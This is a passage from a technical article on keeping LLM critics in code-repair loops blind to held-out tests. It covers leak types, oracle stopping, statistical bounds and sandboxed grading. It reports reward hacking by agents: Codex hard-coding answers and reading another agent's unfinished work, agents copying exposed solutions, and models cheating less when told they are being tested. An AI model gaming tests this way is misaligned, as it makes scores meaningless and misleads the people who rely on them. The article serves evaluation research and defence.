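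Xie and colleagues removed malformed tests and problems from their training data, but filtering can't add missing tests. ExecuCritic's ρ doesn't solve this problem either, because it measures agreement with the same tests, so a critic that misses whatever the tests miss will look reliable. Cao and He report no reward hacking, meaning no cases of a model earning reward without doing the intended work, and suggest that this is because they tied the critic to test results. Tying the critic to test results protects against scores that contradict the tests, but not against errors in the tests.

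A model with access to files may find a solution to copy instead of solving the task. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), agents exploited exposed reference solutions in 12.33% of attempts on one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. They found the code in places such as leftover build folders and package archives. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. CTRL's critic can't do this because it only reads a prompt, but a critic that can explore a project could.

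Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, made finding new tests the critic's job. For a task s and a program a, the critic proposes a test c, and a separate validator checks it. R(s, a, c) is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The coder and critic train against each other on

max over the coder, min over the critic, of E[R(s, a, c)].

The critic earns a reward only when the test is valid and the program fails it. For the second draft, a test that expects None for [7] would earn the reward, but one that expects an error should not, because the validator should reject it. Neither model is given the reference solution, and the critic would get no reward for dictating a program.

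After training with RLAC on 2,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter coder averaged 56.6% across several benchmarks, up from 55.1%. A method that ran all the available tests on a larger training set reached 55.9% and needed 7.86 million test runs, compared with 192,000 for RLAC.

The critic has to keep learning along with the coder. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the coder learned to avoid the faults the critic usually looked for. When the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%. The coder finally scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of about two problems. The validator also has to be reliable. In a separate experiment on writing biographies, replacing its verdicts with random ones left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

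### Learning from code that survives

Most requests to coding agents come without hidden tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, instead looked at what later happened to the code. For each piece of work, from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished, they calculated

survival = agent-written lines in the final merged change / all lines the agent added or modified.

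If an agent writes 80 lines and 60 remain when the project accepts the change, survival is 0.75. The most successful version of the critic counted work as a success only if its survival was 1.

Only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work had data on code survival. To use the rest for training, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model label 24 features of each record, such as whether the agent skipped testing or the user asked to undo the change. The labelling model never saw whether the code survived. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the features and, where known, survival.

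This critic ranked work that survived above work that didn't in 69% of pairs. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did so in 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Passing a benchmark's tests is evidently quite different from writing code that developers keep.

Wang and colleagues also tested the survival-trained critic on 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Choosing the attempt the critic scored highest solved 73.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Two Claude models had each written four of the attempts, and when the critic chose among only one model's attempts, the gain was just 3.9 points for one model and 2.6 for the other. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from recognising the stronger model's work. The 24 features made the critic more dependable, since a version trained on survival alone did worse than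 a random choice on one model's attempts.

Survival is an imperfect measure of correctness, because faulty code can survive when nobody notices the fault, and correct code can disappear when a project changes direction. Wang and colleagues treat survival as a training signal, not as proof that the code works, and warn that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward hacking. Because this critic outputs only scores and feature predictions, it can't supply a solution, but it also can't identify which line the coder should change.

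## How held-out answers leak into the loop and inflate the score

A critic that could read the held-out answers would often give better advice, so there has to be a good reason for withholding them. The argument has four steps:

1. The final score is worth having because it predicts how the program will do on new cases.
2. It predicts this only if the program treats the held-out cases as it will treat new ones, by computing the output from the input.
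3. A critic that knows the held-out answers can get the coder to write them into the program.
4. The program then scores well whether or not its method works, so the score measures copying and no longer predicts anything.

In the running example, the second draft crashes on [7] and [2, 2]. A critic that knew the correct outputs could recommend this repair:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs in ([7], [2, 2]):
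        return None
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

The repaired program and the third draft both pass all four held-out cases, so both score 100%. But the repaired program crashes on [6], which the third draft handles correctly.

Step 3 is only the claim that the critic can do this. A critic that knew about [7] might well recommend the general fix instead. The argument still holds because both programs get the same score, and someone would have to read the code to find out which one they had. That is easy with a four-line function but much harder with a long email classifier, where the copied answers might be a few oddly specific keywords.

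*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) describes a harness that accidentally made this kind of copying possible. The task was to identify the Quran verses in an error-filled speech-recognition transcript of a recitation and split the transcript by verse. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each had three attempts at writing a program to do this. An agent would change the program, run a scoring script on 258 recordings and keep the change if the error score fell. There was no held-out set, and when the program got a recording wrong, the script printed the correct verse numbers.

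Codex's three programs ended up with 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's had none. One Codex program contained a lookup that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer. Codex's average error score was 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude and 2 for a program that never names a verse. Two of the Codex programs had lower error than the answer key, which scored 0.008 because two of its rows were inconsistent.

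The researchers then held out 107 of the recordings, stopped printing the answers, told the agents about the held-out set and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's new programs contained no hard-coded verse numbers, and its tenfold lead disappeared on the held-out recordings. It still did somewhat better than Claude at identifying and splitting verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, although one of its programs mistook a recording of something else for a recitation. Codex could evidently find a good general method, but the original score couldn't have shown this, because a worse method with more memorised answers might have scored just as well. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study doesn't show which one stopped the memorising.

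### Six leaks, from crude to subtle

Held-out answers can influence the final program even if nobody prints them. The crudest leaks come first in this table.

| Leak | What it would look like in the second-largest task |
|---|---|
| Answers in the prompt | The critic reads that [7] and [2, 2] should give None. |
| Failing held-out inputs | The critic reads that the draft crashed on [7]. |
| Pass or fail results | The critic reads that the draft failed two of the four held-out cases. |
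| Oracle stopping | The harness ends the loop at the third draft because it passes all four. |
| Choosing the best round | The harness runs every round, then submits the draft with the highest held-out score. |
| Tuning on the test set | A researcher looks at the held-out results and adds "check very short lists" to the critic's prompt. |

Answers can get into a prompt by accident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 audit that found solution leakage in 32.67% of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. Answers can also reach an agent outside the prompt. In a run that Askarbekuly and colleagues later discarded, Codex used shared version-control data to read another agent's unfinished program. Claude twice saved notes addressed to "future runs" in its long-term memory.

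How much a failing input reveals about the held-out answer depends on the task. A critic given the failing input [7] can work out the answer from the specification. When the task is to sort emails into complaints and questions, the critic can infer the answer without the specification. If the program labeled an email a complaint and the harness reports a failure, the answer must be "question".

Repeated pass-or-fail results can reveal the held-out answers, even though a single result reveals little. Suppose a harness holds out 200 of these emails and returns the number correct after each attempt. Someone could submit 200 arbitrary labels, change one at a time, and keep only the changes that raise the score. After trying all 200 changes, they would have every label right without reading any of the emails.

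*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that gets a misleading score with fewer attempts. The attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list that scores above 50% agrees with the answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 50 random lists for 200 emails, the combined list would get about 61% right on average, but still only 50% on any other emails. A critic is unlikely to do this on purpose, but a loop that keeps whatever raises the score can pick up accidental advantages in much the same way.

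Some evidence suggests that models can overfit to a test they have never read. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used model-written tests to guide repairs on 449 GitHub issues and kept the benchmark's official tests hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first drafts passed the model-written test, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The loop then worked on the other 220 drafts and got 22 to pass the model-written test, but 14 of these (63.6%) failed the hidden tests. When the model learned only whether a draft had passed, the loop got 14 drafts to pass, and 8 (57.1%) failed the hidden tests.

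These numbers are small, and the drafts that needed repair were probably for harder issues, which would raise the failure rate even without overfitting. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the evidence on machine-written patches, also cautions that the result concerns one loop and doesn't show that all test-guided repair lowers quality. But the loop made a pass on the model-written test less informative, and the same could happen to a held-out test if the harness reported the test's results to the critic.

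### Oracle stopping

Oracle stopping can give a high score to a model with no skill. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. If the harness allows up to three tries and stops as soon as the answer is right, the model fails only when all three tries are wrong. That happens 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so the model scores 87.5%. Without the oracle, it would have to submit one guess without knowing whether it was right, and it would score 50%.

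Oracle stopping also protects correct drafts. The loop ends before the critic can review them, so the regression rate is zero by design. More rounds can then raise the score but not lower it, even if the critic would have broken most of the correct programs had it reviewed them.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how using the correct answers during self-correction affects scores on reasoning tasks. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. Some earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

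| Model and task | First answer | With oracle stopping | One round, no oracle | Two rounds, no oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Self-correction raised every score with oracle stopping and lowered every score without it. Random guessing could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. If the model had responded to each rejection by picking at random from the options it hadn't tried, two more tries would have fixed half of its mistakes and raised its score to 87.9%. Its actual score was 89.7%. Random guessing doesn't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers and a random guess would almost never be right. That gain could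 come from real corrections or just from more attempts.

The fall to 38.1% means GPT-3.5 replaced at least about half of its correct answers with wrong ones. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral prompts with GPT-4-Turbo. Its score still fell in the first round, by 0.5 to 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2.5 to 9.5 points on CommonSenseQA. They concluded that results obtained using correct labels can only be regarded "as indicative of an oracle's performance".

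Huang and colleagues also found that a review round can look more useful than it is when the first prompt is incomplete. In one task from the Self-Refine study, the model had to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly say that every word was required, but the feedback step checked for missing words. Self-correction appeared to raise the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain came from the model first getting the full specification in the critic's round, not from a leaked held-out answer. A fair test of a critic therefore has to give the coder the same specification from the start.

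The models in these experiments are long out of date, and later work has been more favourable to self-correction in general. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods could improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, though models already trained to reason at length gained little. It included methods that use outside tools or extra training, so it doesn't contradict the narrower finding about models with no extra training or outside evidence. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes newer methods that use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, and work that measures separately how often models keep correct answers and how often they fix wrong ones.

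The objection to oracle stopping has held up better. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, classes self-correction with ground-truth answers as "unrealistic" because nobody could use it in a real application. Researchers still run such experiments but may now label them clearly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3B, a small open model, rose from 59% to 85% on CommonSenseQA when an oracle flagged its wrong answers. The paper presents this as a way to study correction separately from the ability to notice a mistake. That is a reasonable use of an oracle, but a user of the model couldn't expect to get 85%.

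### Choosing the best round or prompt

A loop that avoids oracle stopping can still inflate its score by using the held-out answers to choose which version to report. Suppose a critic revises an email classifier five times, and every version would classify 70% of new emails correctly. On 200 held-out emails, each score would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the five scores varied independently, the best of them would average 73.8%, so reporting it would overstate accuracy by almost 4 points on average. Successive versions of one program tend to fail on the same emails, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.

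Tuning prompts on the test set has the same effect, but a person passes on the information. If a researcher tries 20 equally good critic prompts and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score will average about 76% under the same assumptions. This can happen even if the harness never shows a model a held-out result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists choosing settings, checking a stopping condition and an analyst's own decisions among the common ways people reuse held-out data.

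### How much feedback can inflate the score

The amount of feedback limits how misleading the score can be. Let n be the number of held-out cases, and assume that they are independent draws from the same source as future cases. For a program written without any held-out feedback, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score differs from its true success rate by more than ε:

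P(gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Now suppose the loop receives B bits of feedback about the held-out cases. A message of B bits can take at most 2^B forms. If the models' random choices are fixed in advance, each form leads to one final program, so the loop can produce at most 2^B programs. The chance that at least one of them has a gap larger than ε is at most 2^B times the chance for a single program. Setting this larger chance equal to d and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d,

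gap ≤ √[(B ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)].

Dwork and colleagues gave the general form of this argument. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply it to AI agents that build machine-learning models. It covers adaptive loops, in which each revision depends on the earlier feedback, because it counts every program that any sequence of feedback could lead to. For 200 held-out cases and d = 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

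| Feedback on 200 held-out cases | Bits | Largest gap, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.096 |
| Five yes-or-no replies | 5 | 0.134 |
| Five exact scores | 38 | 0.275 |
| Oracle stopping, up to three tries per case | 317 | 0.747 |
| Pass or fail for every case, in five rounds | 1,000 | above 1, so no guarantee |

An exact score on 200 cases can take 201 values, so it carries at most about 7.65 bits. Five such scores allow almost three times the gap possible without feedback. Oracle stopping reveals much more because it gives separate feedback on every case. Similarly, choosing one of five rounds for the whole test set uses at most 2.3 bits, while choosing the best round separately for each of 200 problems uses up to 464 bits.

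The first row also shows that a small test set can establish little even when nothing leaks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving AI agents that hides the held-out cases from its models and extracts only the held-out pass rate after each round. On its largest test suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The paper treats this close match as evidence that the improvement generalised. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, and the bound for 19 cases with no feedback at all is 31 points. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that these could reveal little beyond gross failure.

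The formula requires independent cases. The four held-out tests for the second-largest function are not independent, because someone chose them to cover particular situations. For a benchmark of 200 separate problems, n can be 200 if the problems are representative of future ones. The bound then applies to the whole loop, including its prompts and settings.

The bound describes the worst case, and ordinary use may inflate the score far less. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, with exact scores on a validation set as feedback. Some runs lasted several hundred rounds, yet the validation scores stayed close to those on a separate holdout set. The researchers then gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout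 result, often because the agents had trained on validation examples.

This is a reason to worry about giving agents access to the cases. It is reassuring about scores, but the reassurance may not extend to a typical repair loop. The validation sets in the main experiment had at least 5,000 examples, which leaves much less room for chance gains than 200 would. The agents also had a neutral prompt that didn't encourage them to exploit the score.

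### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

If a loop must get feedback on held-out cases, the harness can limit how much it gets. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder stores the best error rate so far and releases a new one only when a submission beats it by more than a fixed margin.

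Suppose the step is 2 percentage points and the best error rate so far is 30%. A draft with an error rate of 29% gets the reply "30%". A draft with an error rate of 26% gets the reply "26%", which becomes the new figure to beat. Small lucky gains therefore don't change the reported score, and the random lists in Blum and Hardt's attack become much less useful.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so a 2-point step allows at most about 50 improvements, however many drafts the loop submits. Every other reply repeats the one before, so a list of when the improvements happened and what the new figures were describes all the feedback. The number of bits needed for this list grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Using the same counting argument as above, Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable step, the leaderboard's error for k submissions grows no faster than (log k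 / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, their attack can produce an error that grows as √(k/n).

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this shows mainly that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is exploiting the scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later presented an attack that makes the Ladder's scores badly misleading, and a version of the Ladder that resists it by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores.

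Bertran and colleagues used an even stricter version that returns only one bit, which tells the agent whether a model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, agents did at least as well with this bit as with exact scores. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation cases, the bound on the gap is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With 200 cases, the same formula gives 23.5 points for the seventh improvement.

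Thresholdout, the first of Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout methods, compares a program's average result on the visible data with its average on the held-out data. In a repair loop, the visible data would be the reference examples. If the two averages are close, the harness only confirms this, which reveals very little. If they differ, the program has overfitted the visible data, and the harness returns a corrected figure with random noise added. The harness can run a huge number of these checks as long as it doesn't have to make too many corrections.

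Their second method, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question about the held-out data, such as whether a program gets at least 70% right. It relies on most answers being the expected ones. If the loop asks 100 questions and the harness shuts down after three unexpected answers, only 166,751 sequences of replies are possible, which is about 17 bits instead of 100. For 200 held-out cases, the largest gap falls from 0.427 to 0.198.

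These methods make repeated use of held-out data safer, but a critic that receives their replies is no longer blind, and the guarantees are weak for small test sets. Thresholdout relies on a theorem that, as Dwork and colleagues state it, needs several hundred thousand cases to guarantee an error below 10 points. With a few hundred cases, the harness gets a much stronger guarantee by returning nothing to the critic and scoring the final program once.

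### When the loop may see every test

Programmers normally run a project's tests and fix whatever fails, so hiding test results can seem perverse to them, and a coding tool that ignored the failures would be less useful. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studies repair with the test results visible. The user supplies a task description and a full set of unit tests, and the loop receives the errors from any test that fails and stops when a program passes every test. The paper states that it does not distinguish between public and private tests. Huang and colleagues also accept unit tests as valid feedback when the tests are part of the problem description.

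This is legitimate because a user who has the tests can run the same loop. Stopping on a pass is also legitimate here, although it would be oracle stopping if the tests were held out. The score measures how often the loop finds a program that passes known tests for a given amount of computation, but not how often that program will be right on inputs the tests don't cover. Olausson and colleagues set out to compare the loop with resampling on the first measure, and they note that in real software development, individual pieces of code are unlikely to come with tests.

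Even official tests no longer measure a patch reliably once the repair loop has used them. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues let the loop see the official tests for the new behaviour. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of solved issues rose from 229 to 243 out of 449. But 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests failed the project's regression tests, which check existing behaviour. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 failed them.

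## Keeping the critic blind in practice

Keeping a critic blind depends mostly on decisions that come before the coder writes anything. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
held_out    = random sample of the cases, locked away
development = another random sample
reference   = examples chosen from the rest

settle the prompts, the number of rounds and the rule for
choosing the final program on development, then freeze them

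drafts = [coder(specification, reference)]
repeat for the fixed number of rounds:
    evidence = run(latest draft, reference)
    comment  = critic(specification, reference, latest draft, evidence)
    if comment reports no faults: stop
    add coder(specification, reference, latest draft, comment) to drafts

final = choose(drafts)          # frozen rule, visible evidence only
score = run(final, held_out)    # once
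report the score, the settings and every run
```

Researchers can experiment on the development cases because these don't count towards the score. In a study of programming problems, the development cases are whole problems with all their tests. If the critic keeps missing bugs that involve very short lists in these problems, a researcher can add "check very short lists" to its prompt. For a single data-processing program, such as an email classifier, the development cases are labelled rows. Once researchers freeze the settings, they can add these rows to the reference examples.

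The rule for choosing a draft matters because drafts often tie on the visible evidence. The second and third drafts of the second-largest function both pass the two reference examples. A rule that submits the latest tied draft picks the third, which is correct, while one that submits the earliest picks the second. Either rule is fair if the researcher sets it beforehand, and the researcher can use the development cases to see which works better with a given critic.

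Submitting whatever the critic approves is riskier. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten recent models each reviewed 2,180 finished changes to Python projects, half of them wrong. The models could write and run their own tests. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These were hard cases, because a coding agent had already submitted every wrong change as finished, but a critic at the end of a repair loop reviews much the same kind of code.

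After the final draft is chosen, held-out results can no longer influence the loop, so the harness can also score the first draft on the held-out cases to show how much the critic helped. If the researcher then changes the prompt because of a disappointing score, those cases have become development cases, and the next evaluation will require new ones.

### How many cases to hold back

If a program gets a share p of new cases right, its score on n independent held-out cases has a standard error of

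√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Held-out cases | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | ±17.5 points |
| 40 | 6.3 points | ±12.4 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 800 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |

Halving the standard error of the held-out score takes four times as many held-out cases, and the critic can't learn from any of them. Suppose there are 240 labelled emails, and one in 50 is of a kind that the labeller treats unexpectedly. Holding out 200 leaves a random 40 for the critic, and there is about a 45% chance that none of them is of that kind. Holding out only 40 reduces that chance to 2%, but then a single email moves the score by 2.5 points. With 100 held out, the chance is 6% and the standard error is 4 points, which is probably a better compromise. The critic doesn't need to read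 all 140 remaining emails, because the harness can run the program on them and show it only the failures.

The harness can measure what the critic added more precisely if it scores the first and final drafts on the same cases. Suppose that on 200 cases the loop fixes 16 answers and breaks 6, a gain of 5 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is 2.3 points, compared with about 3.8 if the two drafts were scored on separate sets of 200. With 40 cases, fixing 3 and breaking 1 is also a gain of 5 points, but the standard error is 4.9.

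Like the earlier bound, all of these figures were calculated as if the cases were independent, but several changes to one project tend to succeed or fail together. Cuadron and Gupta list the 95% ranges of several coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 separate tasks, has a range of ±4.4 points. SWE-Milestone grades 98 patches from only seven long tasks, and its range is ±29.8 points. If the patches were independent, its range would be about ±10 points.

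### Choosing the reference examples

The harness should draw the held-out cases at random before anyone chooses the reference examples, because good reference examples are often unusual, and removing them first can make the held-out set too easy. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of the 240 emails right, but only half of the 40 hardest. If someone picks those 40 as reference examples and holds out the rest, the classifier scores 86%. Related cases, such as emails from the same conversation, also need to stay on the same side of the split.

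Once the held-out cases are locked away, the reference examples can be chosen from the rest by any method, such as covering each branch of the specification. Rehan (2026) does this in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* for customer-service agents and similar systems, where the product is a prompt with tool descriptions instead of a program. In a similar loop, one coding agent turns a specification into tests, and another revises the prompt until the visible tests pass. For each branch of the specification's decision tree, the main test is visible and variants are hidden, such as the same request in different words or an order worth exactly the refund limit. Between 40% and 70% of the tests are visible, depending on the specification.

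For the second-largest task, this method would show the critic one ordinary list, such as [3, 1, 2], and one list without a second distinct value, such as [7]. The first draft, `sorted(xs)[-2]`, crashes on [7], so the critic learns immediately that the None branch is missing. But the examples no longer include a repeated value. A coder could return None for lists with fewer than two items, pass both examples and still get [5, 5, 4] wrong. Two examples can't cover all three behaviours, so without a third, the critic would have to notice the word "distinct" in the specification.

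Planted faults can reveal such gaps without using any held-out cases. After TDAD has produced a working prompt, another agent writes faulty versions, such as one that skips an identity check, and the harness counts how many fail at least one visible test. The visible tests caught 86% to 100% of these faults. A researcher could do the same on development problems by deleting one branch from a correct program and checking whether it still passes the reference examples.

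When there are very few labelled cases, cross-validation uses them better than a single split. With 30 emails, holding out 10 gives a standard error of 12.6 points at 80% accuracy. For cross-validation, the harness divides the emails into five groups of six and runs the entire loop five times, each time holding out a different group and giving the critic the other 24. Every email is held out once, so the standard error falls to roughly 7 points. The five runs have to be separate, with no shared memory and no changes to the prompts between them.

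Each run produces a different program, so the result describes the loop rather than any particular program. A program built afterwards from all 30 emails has no held-out score of its own. Labelling more emails may be simpler, since another 170 would take about 85 minutes at half a minute each.

### Public and private tests

Programming benchmarks often have enough tests for each problem to divide them into separate sets. LEAF, a method from October 2026, lets a model attempt a problem up to 24 times, usually with its last attempt and the test feedback in the prompt. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits the tests for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems into public and private halves, using a fixed seed. The model gets feedback only from the public tests. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test in both halves, so including the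 public tests can't inflate the score.

The harness also limits each feedback message to 2,000 characters. If nothing crashes or times out, the message shows at most two wrong answers, those with the shortest inputs and outputs. Tracebacks keep at most three lines of the call history, all from the submitted program, so the harness's own code stays out of the prompt. Even these short messages helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its next attempt after a wrong answer passed the public tests 16.6% of the time with feedback and 3.5% without.

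However, half of the official tests is much more evidence than most users have, so a blind critic in this setup would be better informed than one with the two or three examples in a typical problem statement. The main score also isn't blind, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 24 attempts passes all the tests, which amounts to using the private tests to pick the attempt. Qwen3-8B solved 47.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems by this measure, while its average attempt was correct 29.9% of the time. A loop that had to submit one of the same 24 programs per problem could reach 47.1% only by picking a correct program whenever there was one.

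TDAD's hidden tests have a different limitation, because they closely resemble the visible ones and the same agent writes both. They can detect a prompt that works only for one wording, but not a misreading of the specification that both sets share. In Rehan's trials, prompts that passed every visible test passed 97% of the hidden tests on average, and 78% after the specifications changed. Those averages exclude the unsuccessful trials, which were 1 of 12 before the changes and 5 of 12 after.

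In everyday use, TDAD moves any hidden test that fails into the visible set and runs the loop again. This is sensible for a developer who wants a working product, but it inflates the hidden pass rate. Suppose an agent fails 4 of 20 hidden tests and the harness makes those 4 visible. The old version passes the other 16, so its hidden pass rate becomes 100% before anything is fixed. Adding 4 new hidden tests would still favour the old version, because it is already known to pass the other 16. A fair score needs an entirely new hidden set, and TDAD's benchmark trials use new tests each time.

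### Grading in a throwaway copy

A harness can keep hidden tests out of every prompt and still leave them on the disk where the coder works. BOBA, a benchmark by Cuadron and Gupta, gives a coding agent 20 consecutive requests on the same project and runs hidden tests after each one. The grader runs in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files, and receives only the code the agent has committed.

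In an earlier version of one experiment, the harness copied the hidden tests into the agent's own container to grade a request, then saved the result with the tests still in it. The agent could then read the tests for all earlier requests, though not those for the next request's new behaviour. In the later version, the harness takes a snapshot of the project before adding any tests, grades a throwaway copy, and lets the agent continue from the clean original.

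This accident made it possible to measure the effect of the visible tests. For the two models with clean runs in both versions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, leaving the earlier tests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points. Both models already succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time with the tests hidden, so the gain removed more than half of their remaining failures. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gain to the earlier tests showing the agent when it broke existing behaviour, which the hidden grading also checked, and revealing names and conventions that the next request's tests relied on. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

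The leak barely affected the intended comparison between agents building on their own code and agents building on human code. It raised both groups' scores about equally, so the difference between them stayed the same within the margin of error. A study with a leak may therefore still rank two methods correctly, but only if the leak helps both equally.

The environment has to keep held-out answers away from the critic, because an instruction won't. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every model tested went looking for hidden answers on hard coding problems. Older figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, show that an instruction may do little. Models cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked them to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

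Some of the newest models cheat much less than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports how often agents cheat across 25 ordinary scenarios. In its November 2026 reports, the rates included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These figures compare models at one time, so they don't show whether cheating is declining overall.

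A low cheating rate in a test may also partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post that describes its results as tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less than earlier models overall. But on one task, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

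Isolating the hidden tests doesn't stop a coder from gaming the visible ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The experiments used teams of agents, but a similar risk may apply to repair loops. If the critic catches a draft that hard-codes the reference examples, the harness should probably remove that draft from the prompt instead of leaving it there with the critic's objection. Separate runs shouldn't share a record of past attempts either. TDAD requires a separate session for each role, even when one model fills them all, because a model that has written the hidden tests still has them in its context.

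### What to disclose

A reader can't confirm that a critic was blind from the word "held-out" in a paper. The following details make most leaks possible to check:

| What the paper discloses | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Number of reference, development and held-out cases, and how and when the researchers split them | Whether the held-out cases are representative, and how precise the score is |
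| Every prompt template, with at least one complete prompt that the critic received | Whether the critic saw answers, held-out inputs or results |
| The stopping rule, the choosing rule and when the researchers fixed them | Whether the held-out answers ended the loop or picked the draft |
| How many times anyone scored the held-out cases, including for abandoned versions | Whether the researchers tuned the loop on them |
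| Where the grader runs, and which files and network services the models can reach | Whether a model could find the answers itself |
| Who wrote the specification, and from what | Whether it hints at particular tests |
| Results for every run, with failures and crashes | Whether the average leaves out bad runs |
| Final programs and full transcripts | Whether a program contains copied answers |

The specification can carry information from the hidden tests. In BOBA, a language model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added, with instructions to describe the required behaviour without mentioning the tests. This is a reasonable way to ensure the request covers everything the tests check, but it also means that the agent's instructions come from the ground truth. The same task may be harder when a user writes the request without knowing the tests.

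Transcripts matter because a score can miss gaming that is obvious in the code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where coding agents could easily cheat and compared ways to detect the cheating. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests added very little.

Models may also have seen the answers in training, which no harness can prevent. A paper can at least give the dates of its tasks and the training cut-off of each model. Cuadron and Gupta also tested for memorised code and found that three Claude models reproduced 14% to 19% of the sampled code changes almost word for word. The models did not complete measurably more of the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 points either way, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

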